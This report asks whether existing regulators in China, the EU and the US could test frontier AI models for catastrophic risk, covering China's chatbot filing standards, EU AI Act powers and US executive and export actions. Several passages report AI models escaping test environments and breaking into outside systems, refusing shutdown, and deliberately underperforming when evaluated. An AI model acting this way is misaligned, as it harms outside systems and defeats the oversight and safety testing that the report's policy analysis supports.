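# Adding Frontier-Risk Testing to Existing Regulation: What Carries Over and What Technical Capacity Is Missing

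## The question and the parts of a regulatory test

Medicines regulators review clinical trial results before a drug goes on sale, aviation authorities certify aircraft, and financial supervisors make banks show that their systems can withstand an attack. Since 2023, a handful of governments have also begun to examine the large general-purpose artificial intelligence models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Some officials and researchers fear that the most capable of these models could help a person carry out a devastating cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act in ways that nobody can stop. They disagree about whether existing regulators can test for these dangers.

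One answer is for regulators to add the new dangers to the list of things they already test for. China's internet regulator examines public chatbots before launch, chiefly for forbidden content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes that registration also depend on a written safety policy from the developer and a pass on tests for catastrophic risk. Miles Kodama makes the case more bluntly in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a blog post in which he speaks only for himself. He argues that since Chinese regulators already make developers test their models against a list of thirty-one risks, they can certainly make them "run some bio-uplift evals", which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do in biology without it.

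In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don’t Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University make a related argument about the United States. They use the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must by law set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their parts, whether or not a part contains AI. They expect that most agencies that review their own powers will also find they have the authority they need. But they acknowledge that agencies will have to overhaul their testing standards and that many will have to hire more technical staff. An autopilot is also an easier case than a general-purpose model, which doesn't belong to a single industry and so may not be any particular agency's responsibility.

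The other answer is that catastrophic risk differs in kind from the items on the existing lists, and that regulators lack the expertise, access to developers and facilities to test for it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of planned US-China talks on AI safety, calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap". It says that in both countries the people who know how to evaluate the most capable models often have no power over their release, while the agencies with that power lack the specialists. Interpreting a benchmark score, or working out how the conditions of use change the risk, takes regular contact with the leading developers, which only one small centre in the US government really has.

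The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also found this pattern in a wider comparison of 24 countries, based on public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The assessment covers arrangements that outsiders can verify from public documents, so it is a poor guide to how good any country's testing is.

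The two answers partly concern different things. Kodama claims that Chinese regulators have both the legal authority and the operational capacity, but the thirty-one-item list is mainly evidence of authority. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that developers run the tests in that standard themselves or choose an outside firm to do it, although the authorities then run their own tests. Recognizing that a developer ran a weak biology test takes a different skill from writing a rule that requires one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on the quality of the evaluations and that self-auditing can bring opacity or underreporting. The Asia Society's argument is also limited, because it describes where the specialists work in 2026, and governments can hire or move specialists. The remaining dispute is over how much capacity a regulator would have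 to add, and at which step.

### Five parts of a routine

A regulatory routine is the procedure a regulator repeats for each product. It has five parts: a trigger, a file the firm submits, a test or inspection, a decision, and follow-up once the product is in use.

For a new medicine in the United States, for example, the trigger is the company's wish to sell it, because the law forbids sale without approval. The company submits its trial results and a description of how it makes the drug. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration re-examine the trial data, and inspectors visit the factories. The agency then approves or rejects the drug. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the agency can require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

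The agency usually relies on the company's trials instead of running its own. It can do this because decades of practice have established what a sound trial looks like, and its reviewers can recognise an unsound one. The US road-safety agency, by contrast, does its own testing. It crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and shares the data with the public. The Associated Press contrasts this routine with AI testing in *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a story on the site of the Spanish-language broadcaster América TeVé. Either arrangement can work, but a routine for catastrophic AI risk needs at least a method settled enough for a regulator to audit the developer's work or a regulator with the means to do the work itself.

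Some of the five parts also fit AI models badly. A drug company earns nothing from a drug until it sells it, so sale is a natural trigger. But an AI developer can use a new model internally long before any customer sees it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, lists detecting such non-public uses among the main reasons to give officials a continuous view into these firms. Withdrawal is also a poor fit, because a regulator can pull a medicine from pharmacies, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

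### Models, risks and tests

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example in 2026. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so officials who need a fixed threshold have to pick a proxy. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes a draft Chinese export rule of October 2026 that would cover a frontier model if it meets any of three conditions: two trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard.

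*Frontier risk* is the risk of severe, wide-scale harm from such a model, chiefly through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. An example would be an untrained person spreading a pathogen that a model taught him to make. For a sense of scale, Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI built it with a US government testing centre and tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time.

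Those percentages depend partly on how hard the tester tried. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance with tools, prompting, further training or more computing power. For example, a tester might give a model a command line and a hundred attempts at breaking into a practice server, where an ordinary user would ask once. Without elicitation, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that the tester stopped too early.

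*Safeguards* are measures that keep people from misusing a capable model, such as refusals, filters and limits on who has access. For example, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. *Control* is a broader term for all measures that limit what a model can do or reach: safeguards, containment (the closed computing environment where a developer or tester runs the model), monitoring, protection of the weights (the trained model's files) from theft, and the ability to stop the model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that, under recent voluntary US guidance, a developer should confirm that containment holds before letting AI agents (systems that carry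 out multi-step tasks by themselves) resume work after one has acted outside its limits.

### Why capability and containment need separate checks

A test of what a model can do is weak evidence about how well its developer contains it, and the reverse is also true. DualChem shows the difference within a single set of questions. Accuracy measures capability, while whether the model answers at all reflects its safeguards. The safeguards performed poorly, with models answering in most scenarios even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use. The two measurements also require opposite methods. A tester measuring capability wants refusals switched off because they hide what the model knows, but a tester measuring safeguards leaves them on and tries to get around them.

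Containment is even harder to measure with a set of questions. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Such an escape depends on both the model's ability and the environment's security, and a better environment might have contained the same model. To check the environment, an inspector has to look beyond the model at network settings, staff permissions, logs and the procedure for shutting the system down. Few governments are ready to do so. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for limiting a model's permissions and controlling its deployment.

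The two checks can also lead to different decisions. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, strong safeguards may make a dangerous capability tolerable. If the developer publishes the weights, safeguards count for much less, because users can run the files on their own machines and change the settings. Some developers reduce the capability itself, as Tencent did when it cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it this November. To confirm that reduction, a regulator would have to test what the model can still do, because inspecting Tencent's filters would not be enough.

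### Who can compel and who can measure

A *regulator* can make a firm do things it would rather not do. Wills lists the powers officials would need over AI developers: to read internal documents, request further information about worrying systems, delay a deployment, require changes, and in extreme cases revoke a licence. A *testing institute* is a public body that evaluates models but cannot approve or forbid them. It works by agreement with the developer, who decides what to do with the findings.

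Five sets of public bodies matter most here.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, examines public generative AI services before launch and can keep them offline if they do not satisfy it, as Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found from interviews with Chinese lawyers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models.
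- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading developers. The government has recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British counterpart, and its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems.
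- State offices in California and New York receive, or will soon receive, incident reports from large developers, under laws that also oblige those developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027.

The CAC and the AI Office are regulators, while CAISI and AISI are testing institutes. The state offices fit neither description well, because their laws require disclosure and impose fines on firms that break the rules, but rely on developers to do the testing. China also has testers without regulatory powers, such as CAICT, a research institute with government ties. It published evaluations of 15 Chinese models in July 2025 and rated two high risk, but left most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

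Test results have little effect when the body that produces them has no power to act on them. CAISI cannot delay a model's release, so publication is a large part of whatever leverage it has. The Asia Society notes that CAISI lost this leverage in June 2026, when administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government put a new executive order into effect.

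### When a routine extends

Adding a frontier-risk question to a form is easy, so this report uses a strict definition of coverage. An existing routine *extends* to frontier risk only if the same staff, powers and methods, modestly enlarged, would yield a result that could justify stopping a release. Modest enlargements include a few specialist hires, a new set of test questions or an amended guideline, but not a secure laboratory, a supply of classified intelligence about weapons or a new statute. If a regulator gets its answer by sending the model to a testing institute, that may be an excellent arrangement, but the regulator's own routine has not extended, because the institute did the part the regulator could not.

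The test result must also be strong enough to justify either blocking or passing a model. A regulator who blocks a model has to defend the finding against a developer with more engineers and computing power. Passing a model is justified only if the testing was rigorous enough that a dangerous model would probably have failed.

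## China's filing test: a regulator that already examines models before release

China's filing process has all five parts of a regulatory routine. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must send the CAC a file, let officials try the model, and wait until they accept it. If any existing procedure could cover frontier risk by adding a few questions, this one probably could. But officials adapted it from a registry for a different kind of software, and the underlying law still reads like a rule for registering products after launch.

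### How a registry became a test

The registry began in March 2022 with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which video or news item a user sees next. Within ten working days of starting a service, a provider had to report its name and the algorithm's type and field of use, and submit its own assessment of the algorithm. Bit Wise infers from the post-launch deadline that the drafters intended a simple registration. The duty applied only to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. Rules on synthetic media repeated the duty in late 2022, and the Interim Measures for generative AI did so in nearly the same terms in July 2023.

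Officials then kept the old registration, which is largely a formality, and added a much harder one for generative AI products that are open to the public. The text of the Measures doesn't describe this arrangement, which Chinese lawyers call a dual registration system. In 2024 the CAC had no separate name for the harder procedure, and the main official sign that it existed was a separate list of the models that had passed. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise, who pieced the steps together from policy documents and interviews between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another.

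A company usually goes through the ordinary registration first. If its product is open to the public, it then prepares a longer file, which contains:

- a security self-assessment
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the set of questions it used to test the model.

The company also creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC so officials can question the model before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company trains the model further and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

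Some lawyers said the provincial offices run these tests, while others said the offices only forward the documents to Beijing. The practice may vary by province. Some also said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, which they did not name. The CAC had not published the questions its examiners ask, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content control is the top priority. After launch, the CAC appears to stay in touch with the company, much as it does with social media platforms.

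The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245 services, according to the CAC's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 of them in September and October, a little over two a day. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that call a model already on the national list.

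Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. According to one of the lawyers, a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and reapply, although some may repeat this process for a long time. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of 305 Chinese models had registered. But academic institutions had built 60 of those models and may never have meant to put them online.

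### What the developer has to measure

The test questions in the file follow rules first published in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The document, usually called TC260-003, lists the thirty-one risks Kodama refers to when he argues that regulators could add biology tests, and sorts them into five groups. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

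The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering all of these risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. It also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, presumably because a model could otherwise pass by refusing all political questions. The developer then samples questions from each set and scores the model's responses.

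| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by keyword search or automatic classifier | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions for each method of checking | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
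| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

If the company does the assessment itself, the people responsible for it must sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

In practice, provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, cited by ChinaTalk. NetEase advises its customers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

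None of this requires a developer to red-team its model, which means having testers deliberately try to get the model to break its rules. The draft national standard of May 2024, which largely copied TC260-003, required only question-and-answer tests. A model could therefore pass even if it would give a forbidden answer to a user who claims to need it for academic research, although ChinaTalk adds that such a simple trick doesn't work on the Chinese chatbots on the market.

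The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), came into force on 1 November 2025 and keeps the thirty-one risks and all the pass marks in the table. The recommended numbers of questions are now in an appendix for reference, while the main text requires the 90% pass mark for the model's answers. The questions must also cover every language and every medium, such as images or video, that the service supports.

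Some of the additions are closer to frontier-risk testing. Developers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. TC260-003 already required developers to keep the training environment separate from the one customers use, and the final standard adds a method for verifying this, in which an assessor inspects servers, virtual networks and access lists. The stated purpose of the separation is to prevent data leaks and improper access, so nobody has to show that the environment would contain a model that tried to escape. Still, Chinese assessors now have written instructions for inspecting something other than a model's answers.

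### The clause on weapons and deception

One sentence in TC260-003 addressed frontier risk. It told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 included no test questions, sample or pass mark for these risks.

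The placement of the sentence on weapons and deception weakened it further. It is in chapter four, among the general provisions, but the safety assessment requires a developer to record a result for each provision of chapters five to eight. A company could therefore complete the whole assessment without testing for any of these dangers.

The May 2024 draft of the national standard then dropped it, as ChinaTalk noticed, and the final version did not restore it. Neither its requirements nor its list of risks mentions weapons, deception or self-replication. The nearest entries on the list are the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". An examiner might use the catch-all to ask a model for instructions on making a nerve agent, but a refusal would be evidence only about the model's safeguards.

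### Registration or licence

The CAC's ability to hold back a dangerous model depends on whether the filing works as a registration or a licence, and two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described it in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators began to treat registration as licensing in practice, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

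The wording of the rules supports Zhang's account. Article 17 of the Interim Measures sends generative AI providers to the same registry as recommendation algorithms, which allows filing after launch. But Sheehan's account seems closer to what happens with chatbots. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed had taken companies through the process, and they described test accounts, repeated rounds of changes and officials who could keep a product offline. Part of the disagreement may come from two procedures having similar names, because Zhang's account fits the ordinary algorithm registration quite well.

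If Sheehan is right, the CAC can block a model's release by not accepting its filing, whereas an official who only kept a register would need another legal ground to intervene. But this power is informal. TC260-003 allowed a company to report that it had only "partially" met the requirements if it explained the shortfall, and did not say what would happen next. This informality lets the CAC ask new questions without waiting for a new law. It would also make a refusal on frontier-risk grounds hard to defend, since the company could point out that no published rule specified what to test or what score was needed.

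The interviews date from the first half of 2024, when the lawyers said the procedure was constantly changing. Later accounts still treat filing as a condition of launch. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, states that developers must file all public-facing models before launch.

### The case for adding frontier tests

The legal part of the argument is strong, at least for public chatbots. Article 17 requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and leaves the content of the assessment to other documents, which officials can change much more easily than a law. TC260, for example, included weapons in one document and left them out of the next within about three months. Zhang and colleagues propose making registration depend on a safety policy and a pass on catastrophic-risk tests, which would also rely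 on changing these documents.

The CAC's examiners can also already try a model before the public does, and they have a continuing relationship with the company afterwards. Testing institutes elsewhere must negotiate for both. The self-assessment would be an obvious place to report test results on biology or cyberattacks, signed by someone accountable for them.

Chinese officials also already consider the dangers worth attention. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV's *Explained*, the framework warns that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, names both the misuse of AI for weapons and loss of control. It adds a sudden leap in intelligence to the earlier scenario and makes preventing loss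 of control one of its governing principles.

The newest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), is more concrete. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down or broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems. It also describes models that notice they are being evaluated and deliberately perform worse, and warns that this threatens the validity of safety tests. The question banks in the filing do not account for this problem and rest on the assumption that a model answers an examiner as it would anyone else.

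According to its preface, the framework is meant to build a consensus on practice. It is not a test, and a company's place on the CAC's list depends on the filing instead. The gap between the two documents is odd, since the same committee is behind both. Its experts describe models that might fake an evaluation, while developers seeking approval count how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer.

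### Where the filing falls short

The most serious difficulty is that the test checks a model's answers, not its capability. An ordinary test account presumably gives the examiner the finished product, with filters the examiner can't turn off. A pass mark that allows one bad answer in ten makes no sense where a single correct recipe could be enough to cause serious harm. The CAC could quickly add fifty questions on pathogens to its question bank, but this would only somewhat improve its test of refusals.

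Under the strict definition of extension, the CAC's powers over public chatbots carry over to frontier risk, but its testing method does not. Outsiders cannot judge whether its staff could manage a different method, because nobody has published who the staff are.

The volume of filings looks like an equally serious problem, but it is probably easier to solve. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller number of high-risk models. Filings have since increased. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 services by the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) adds 446 for 2025, and the CAC accepted another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. But few of these services can be near the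 frontier, and Qian notes that many are adaptations of other developers' open models. Examiners could test a handful of the strongest models in depth and leave the rest to the existing procedure.

To do so they would need to know which models those are, and the filing is a poor way to find out. Qian found that the records list families of models, not individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, both come under the single entry from the company's first filing. The standard requires developers to arrange their own new assessment after an important update, but ChinaTalk found little clarity about which updates count. A company might therefore file a modest chatbot and later release a much more capable model under the same name without officials testing it. This may not matter much for political content, since officials can watch what a chatbot tells the public and complain, but a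 jump in the ability to find software vulnerabilities would be much harder to notice.

The filing requirement depends on a service's influence over the public, and Qian points out that it doesn't cover companies' internal deployments or non-public research.

Responsibility is also split among ministries. The CAC runs the filing, but a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is building a separate safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre was recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 because it considered current frameworks inadequate for complex safety governance. The benchmark will include stress tests and attempts to bypass a model's safety barriers, which the filing standard does not require. It will measure six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness,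 fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover thirty-one risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, which the centre helped to draft. The new test will therefore probably assess much the same risks as the old one, but more rigorously. The announced dimensions do not include weapons or cyberattack, and no ministry has a clear mandate to test for them.

### Who in China could run the tests

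Some Chinese institutions have people who study these dangers. CAICT, the state-linked research academy, has gone beyond evaluating chatbots' answers. Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at its AI institute, described the work in Xinhua's late-October article *AI越界警示* (2026). After foreign developers disclosed that models had broken out of their tests, CAICT tried to reproduce the behaviour. Under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu warns against reading too much into such results, partly because some evaluations switch off safeguards that are on for ordinary users.

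She also writes that China needs better methods for evaluating models during development, testing them for dangerous autonomous abilities, and monitoring them after release. She calls for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and for new tests whenever a developer gives a model more tools or wider permissions. Since she is an official at CAICT, her request suggests that the filing doesn't already include these tests.

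Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published evaluations of frontier models for cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, and self-replication. It also helped draft TC260-003, so at least one institution in China has experience with both frontier-risk testing and the filing test. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing bodies that includes CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, so its testing capacity depends on its members. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is also a research body and lacks the CAC's authority over releases.

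No public evidence shows that findings from any of these institutions reach the officials who decide on a filing. Neither TC260-003 nor the final standard gives the institutions a role in the decision. A developer may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told ChinaTalk in 2024 that essentially nobody did. One of these institutions could be among the agencies that test models for the CAC, whose names Bit Wise's lawyers either didn't know or wouldn't give. If so, part of the connection already exists.

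Developers' own results might fill some of the gap, but few are public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately. If the CAC began to demand frontier-risk results, some might already have a report to submit, while others would have to begin testing.

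### New rules in 2026

Little of the Chinese government's work on AI rules in the second half of the year has affected the filing. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the requirement for exporters to register covered transfers took effect immediately, while the ministry takes comments on the draft. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, mentioned the risk that malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

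The draft thresholds for size and ranking would identify the strongest models, which the filing can't do. But they apply when a company sends technology abroad, and the draft leaves out open-source technology, the form in which many leading Chinese developers release their models. A commerce official would learn that a very large model existed, but not whether it was dangerous.

The work on AI agents has more to do with control. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in a policy on agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models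 that escape from test environments and attack real systems.

China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world. It would bind companies directly, unlike the filing standard, which ChinaTalk describes as recommended. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a secondhand summary of press reports from early November, describes plans for a wider set of standards that would begin at the development stage, but gives no timetable. If the agent standard required companies to show they can stop a running agent, and the CAC asked for that evidence in the filing, Chinese examiners would have their first routine check of whether companies can control their agents.

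## Legal power: which models a regulator can call in

To test a model, a regulator first needs legal authority to demand it from the developer. Governments can look for that authority in existing laws or pass a new law about AI models. The choice affects how soon regulators can act and which models they can demand.

Existing law works best where AI is part of a product that an agency already regulates. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Corrigan and Daniels use the example of the Federal Aviation Administration and point out that such an agency can start at once, without waiting for a divided Congress. It also employs people who know the industry, and Corrigan and Daniels think it is easier to teach those people how AI works than to teach AI specialists the details of every field that uses it.

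These advantages disappear with a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector until someone uses it. The aviation authority can set standards for a model in a cockpit, but no sector regulator has a reason to check beforehand whether someone could use the same model at home to plan a biological attack.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews US federal powers that could apply to the model itself. It covers laws on defence production, exports, emergencies, consumer protection and dangerous pathogens, and concludes that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, although some could support parts of one. The Biden administration had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. That requirement depended on an executive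 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The European statute

The European Union wrote a new law, the AI Act, which places duties on companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, and heavier duties on those whose model carries "systemic risk". A model counts as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rule.

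A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users. It can do so after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, for example.

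The developer of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model under an open licence, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Act therefore covers frontier risk without assigning the model to an industry.

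The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can go through three stages:

- **Information.** Article 91 lets it require documents and other information from the developer.
- **Evaluation.** Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
- **Measures.** Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

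A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model. The arrangement is more like banking supervision, in which officials monitor a firm continuously, than like the licensing of medicines.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

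### How Brussels has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. News reports said that more than thirty companies received requests. According to Mondaq, those requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, but Mondaq does not say how many companies received it.

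The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In October its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions concerned two incidents from the summer. In July an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that both companies had briefed the Commission voluntarily before going public. The AI Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient.

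By early December the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation under Article 92, an order or a fine against a frontier developer. It may be preparing for an evaluation, since *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

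Both incidents happened during testing, the phase where it is least clear how far the Act applies. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Regnier rejects this in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market.

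The wording gives the lawmakers a good argument. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model makes a similar exception. The Commission's position seems stronger for a model already on sale than for an experimental one that nobody outside the company has used, because once a model is on sale, the developer's duty to manage its risks continues through later testing.

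### The American framework

No US federal law gives a regulator a comparable power to call in a model. The closest substitute is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, security agencies first build a classified benchmark to measure what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

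Participating developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

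All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

The designation depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology would not qualify. Outsiders also can't tell where the threshold lies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities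 and contracts with the Defense Department, assess the models first.

In early August, a White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, since other countries and smaller developers might want to copy or join it.

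### An export rule used to stop a model

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much older power to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Mythos returned first, for approved US organisations, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

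Export controls are best known in AI for limiting who can buy advanced chips, but the US rules can also require licences for software and data. They also treat some transfers of technology to a foreigner inside the country as exports. These provisions are presumably how the rules came to apply to a service running on American computers. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues rated the export rules as likely to see further use in overseeing AI.

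The action was fast, and no other American power described here had stopped a frontier model that was already on sale. It was also imprecise. The order governed who could use the models, and its restriction on foreigners ended up cutting off American customers too. Export law also has no test for dangerous capability, so officials who rely on it must get their evidence elsewhere.

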